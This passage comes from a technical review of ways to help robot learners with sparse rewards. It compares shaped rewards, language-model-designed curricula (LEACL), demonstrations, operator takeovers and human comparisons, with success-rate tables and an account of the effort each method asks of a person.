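Jin and colleagues object that dense rewards can conflict with the standard for accepting a window. For example, a reward for depth would fall whenever the robot pulled a jammed window back, even if that was the only way to free it. A potential-based reward would leave the best policy unchanged, but the robot would still lose reward for pulling back before it had learned that doing so helps. The study didn't test this objection, because it included no version with a shaped reward.

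It also included no physical trial. The simulator reported success instantly and without error, while cameras on a building site would sometimes report it late or wrongly. The simulator also left out crushed wood, sealant and the detailed behaviour of the suction gripper. The trained policies succeeded in 87% to 100% of simulated attempts with three other window sizes. One operator gave all the help, so the results don't show how much they depended on that person's timing.

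### Practising easier versions first

A curriculum gives the learner easier tasks before the full one. Popov and colleagues did something similar when they started Lego attempts partway through a successful stack. Heravi, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *LEACL*, had the language model GPT-4o mini design the curriculum:

1. The model divides a task into subtasks and writes each goal as a condition that a program can check, such as a drawer being open by a certain distance.
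2. It chooses settings that control the difficulty, such as the position of the cabinet, and orders examples from easy to hard.
3. A standard curriculum algorithm adjusts the difficulty to the learner's performance.

The learner gets a reward of 1 for completing a subtask and 0 otherwise. Each attempt ends once the subtask is complete, so the learner can't collect the same reward twice.

Heravi and colleagues compared this with four other methods on simulated household tasks. One was LEAGUE, an earlier method for which they wrote dense rewards by hand. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over five training runs:

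| Method | Open drawer | Bowl on plate | Ketchup in basket | Pot on stove | Mug in microwave |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for the whole task only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Subtasks, sparse rewards, no curriculum | 0 | 11.8 | 0 | 8.2 | 0 |
| LEAGUE: subtasks, dense rewards, no curriculum | 99.4 | 71.0 | 29.8 | 21.1 | 0 |
| LEACL | 99.8 | 90.7 | 89.4 | 60.6 | 75.9 |
| Human-designed curriculum | 99.8 | 96.0 | 86.3 | 79.7 | 89.0 |

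LEACL clearly beat the dense rewards on three tasks and probably on the bowl task, where LEAGUE's result had a 37-point margin of error. The two methods nearly tied on the drawer task. Heravi and colleagues blame dense rewards for "sloppy" behaviour that makes progress without meeting every condition for success. They also found that a reward tuned for a bowl might not suit a ketchup bottle.

However, LEACL and LEAGUE differed in more than their rewards, since LEAGUE had no curriculum and its subtasks had no adjustable difficulty. A fairer test of shaping is to compare LEAGUE with the method that also used subtasks without a curriculum but gave sparse rewards. LEAGUE's dense rewards did better on four tasks, although the lead on the stove task could be chance, and both methods failed on the fifth. Shaping therefore seems to have helped, but less than the curriculum did, and nobody tested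 the two together.

The curriculum that Heravi and colleagues designed by hand beat LEACL on three tasks, by 5 to 19 points. They revised theirs several times, while the language model needed no corrections, although people still had to supply the list of conditions it could use. For a tower, "the third block is in place" would be easy to check. In an arch, however, a badly angled fourth block might pass the same kind of check and bring the structure down later, so a subtask reward can be as misleading as any other hand-written reward.

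### When the learner can't copy the expert

Demonstrations help most when the learner can do what the demonstrator does. Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 work on comparisons, gives the example of an expert who stacks blocks quickly and whose towers stand 99% of the time. A clumsier learner that works at the same speed always knocks its tower over. It should stack more slowly, but the expert never demonstrates that.

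The expert could slow down on purpose, but would have to know what pace the learner can manage. A judge doesn't need to know this in advance, because they can watch the learner's own attempts and prefer a slow tower that stands to a quick one that falls. A judge can also settle trade-offs, such as whether height or stability matters more when the learner can manage only one. The learner can't tell this from demonstrations in which every tower is both tall and stable.

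This is a strong argument against relying on imitation alone, but a weaker one against takeovers. HIL-SERL also rewards the learner's own successes. If the learner's quick towers always fell and some of its slow ones stood, only slow towers would earn a reward, and it could learn to build slowly. The operator also works through the robot's own arm, so the corrections are movements the robot can physically make. Here, a written test checks the finished tower. The village house has no such test, so a person would still have to judge it.

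Inexperienced demonstrators can have the opposite problem. In *Learning to Pick at Non-Zero-Velocity from Interactive Demonstrations* (2021), ten people taught a robot to pick up a small square tower in one continuous movement, but they were generally unable or unwilling to demonstrate it quickly. A robot that only copied them would be slow too, whereas one that also learns from a discounted reward gets more reward for finishing sooner.

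### What each remedy asks of a person

The remedies require different abilities, so the best choice depends partly on who is available:

| Remedy | Skill at the task | Ability to judge | Time | Access to the controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | Enough to finish it | Little | Minutes to hours before training | Needed |
| Takeovers | Enough to rescue a failing attempt | Must spot trouble early | Close attention during training | Needed at a moment's notice |
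| Curriculum | Knowledge of its stages | Must rank difficulty | Several rounds of design | Not needed, but someone must set up the easier tasks |
| Ratings and comparisons | None | Must recognize better work | Hundreds or thousands of answers | Not needed |
| Hand-written shaping | Knowledge of useful steps | Must notice when the reward misleads | Repeated training runs | Not needed, but a program must measure progress |

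Controlling the robot can be demanding. In the pipe-fitting study by You, Ye and colleagues, *Force-Based Robotic Imitation Learning* (2025), the demonstrator wore virtual-reality goggles and held a real robot arm that pushed back whenever the simulated pipes collided. Few building sites would have such equipment, but it lets an expert convey a sense of touch that a key press can't.

Judging usually takes a person less effort than demonstrating. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) call choosing between two robot movements a "low-effort channel" for teaching. They argue that asking for more demonstrations puts the burden back on someone who has already struggled to convey part of the task.

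Merker and colleagues therefore combined the two methods. Their program identifies what a person's demonstrations handled poorly, such as the robot's distance from bystanders. It then shows the person movements that differ in that respect to choose between, with an explanation of what to look at. In a user study, the targeted questions and the explanations each helped the robot learn what people wanted. Similarly, a builder could demonstrate how to place blocks, then answer questions only about qualities the demonstrations left unclear.

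Ratings are quick to give, but *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that a robot needs more of them because each contains little information. In the 2017 experiments by Christiano and colleagues, 700 comparisons at 3 to 5 seconds each would have taken 35 to 58 minutes. That is shorter than most HIL-SERL training sessions, and the judge can work anywhere and take breaks. Ready-made skills like those in SEED could reduce the work for both judges and operators by leaving fewer decisions to supervise.

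Operators who take over from the robot spend less time controlling it as training goes on. In *Hierarchical Residual Policy Learning for Real-World Mobile Manipulation with Sparse Human Guidance* (2026), people controlled 15% to 20% of the robot's steps early in training and at most 3% near the end. Software can also handle some of the remaining interventions. *UniIntervene* (2026) reports 57% fewer human interventions than HIL-SERL and 8.6% higher average success on five real tasks, including inserting a memory card.

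A pretrained model can also provide hints in place of a demonstrator. In *Vision-Language-Action Jump-Starting for Reinforcement Learning Robotic Agents* (2026), Moroncelli, Zanetti and colleagues used such a model to occasionally suggest a direction of movement. The learner chose how far to move, and the suggestions stopped once its reward began to improve. On several simulated tasks, the learner needed less than half as much practice.

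None of these studies had the same people spend equal time writing rewards, judging attempts, taking over and designing a curriculum for one building task. *Correct Me if I am Wrong* (2021) comes closest by comparing different kinds of feedback in robot manipulation. A mixture of corrections and evaluative feedback worked best, and training on a real robot took less than an hour.

Other results are mixed. In the BASALT contest, teams that scripted the building of a house did better than those that learned from comparisons. But Tan and colleagues' progress reward beat a sparse reward on real robots, though with a different learning algorithm.
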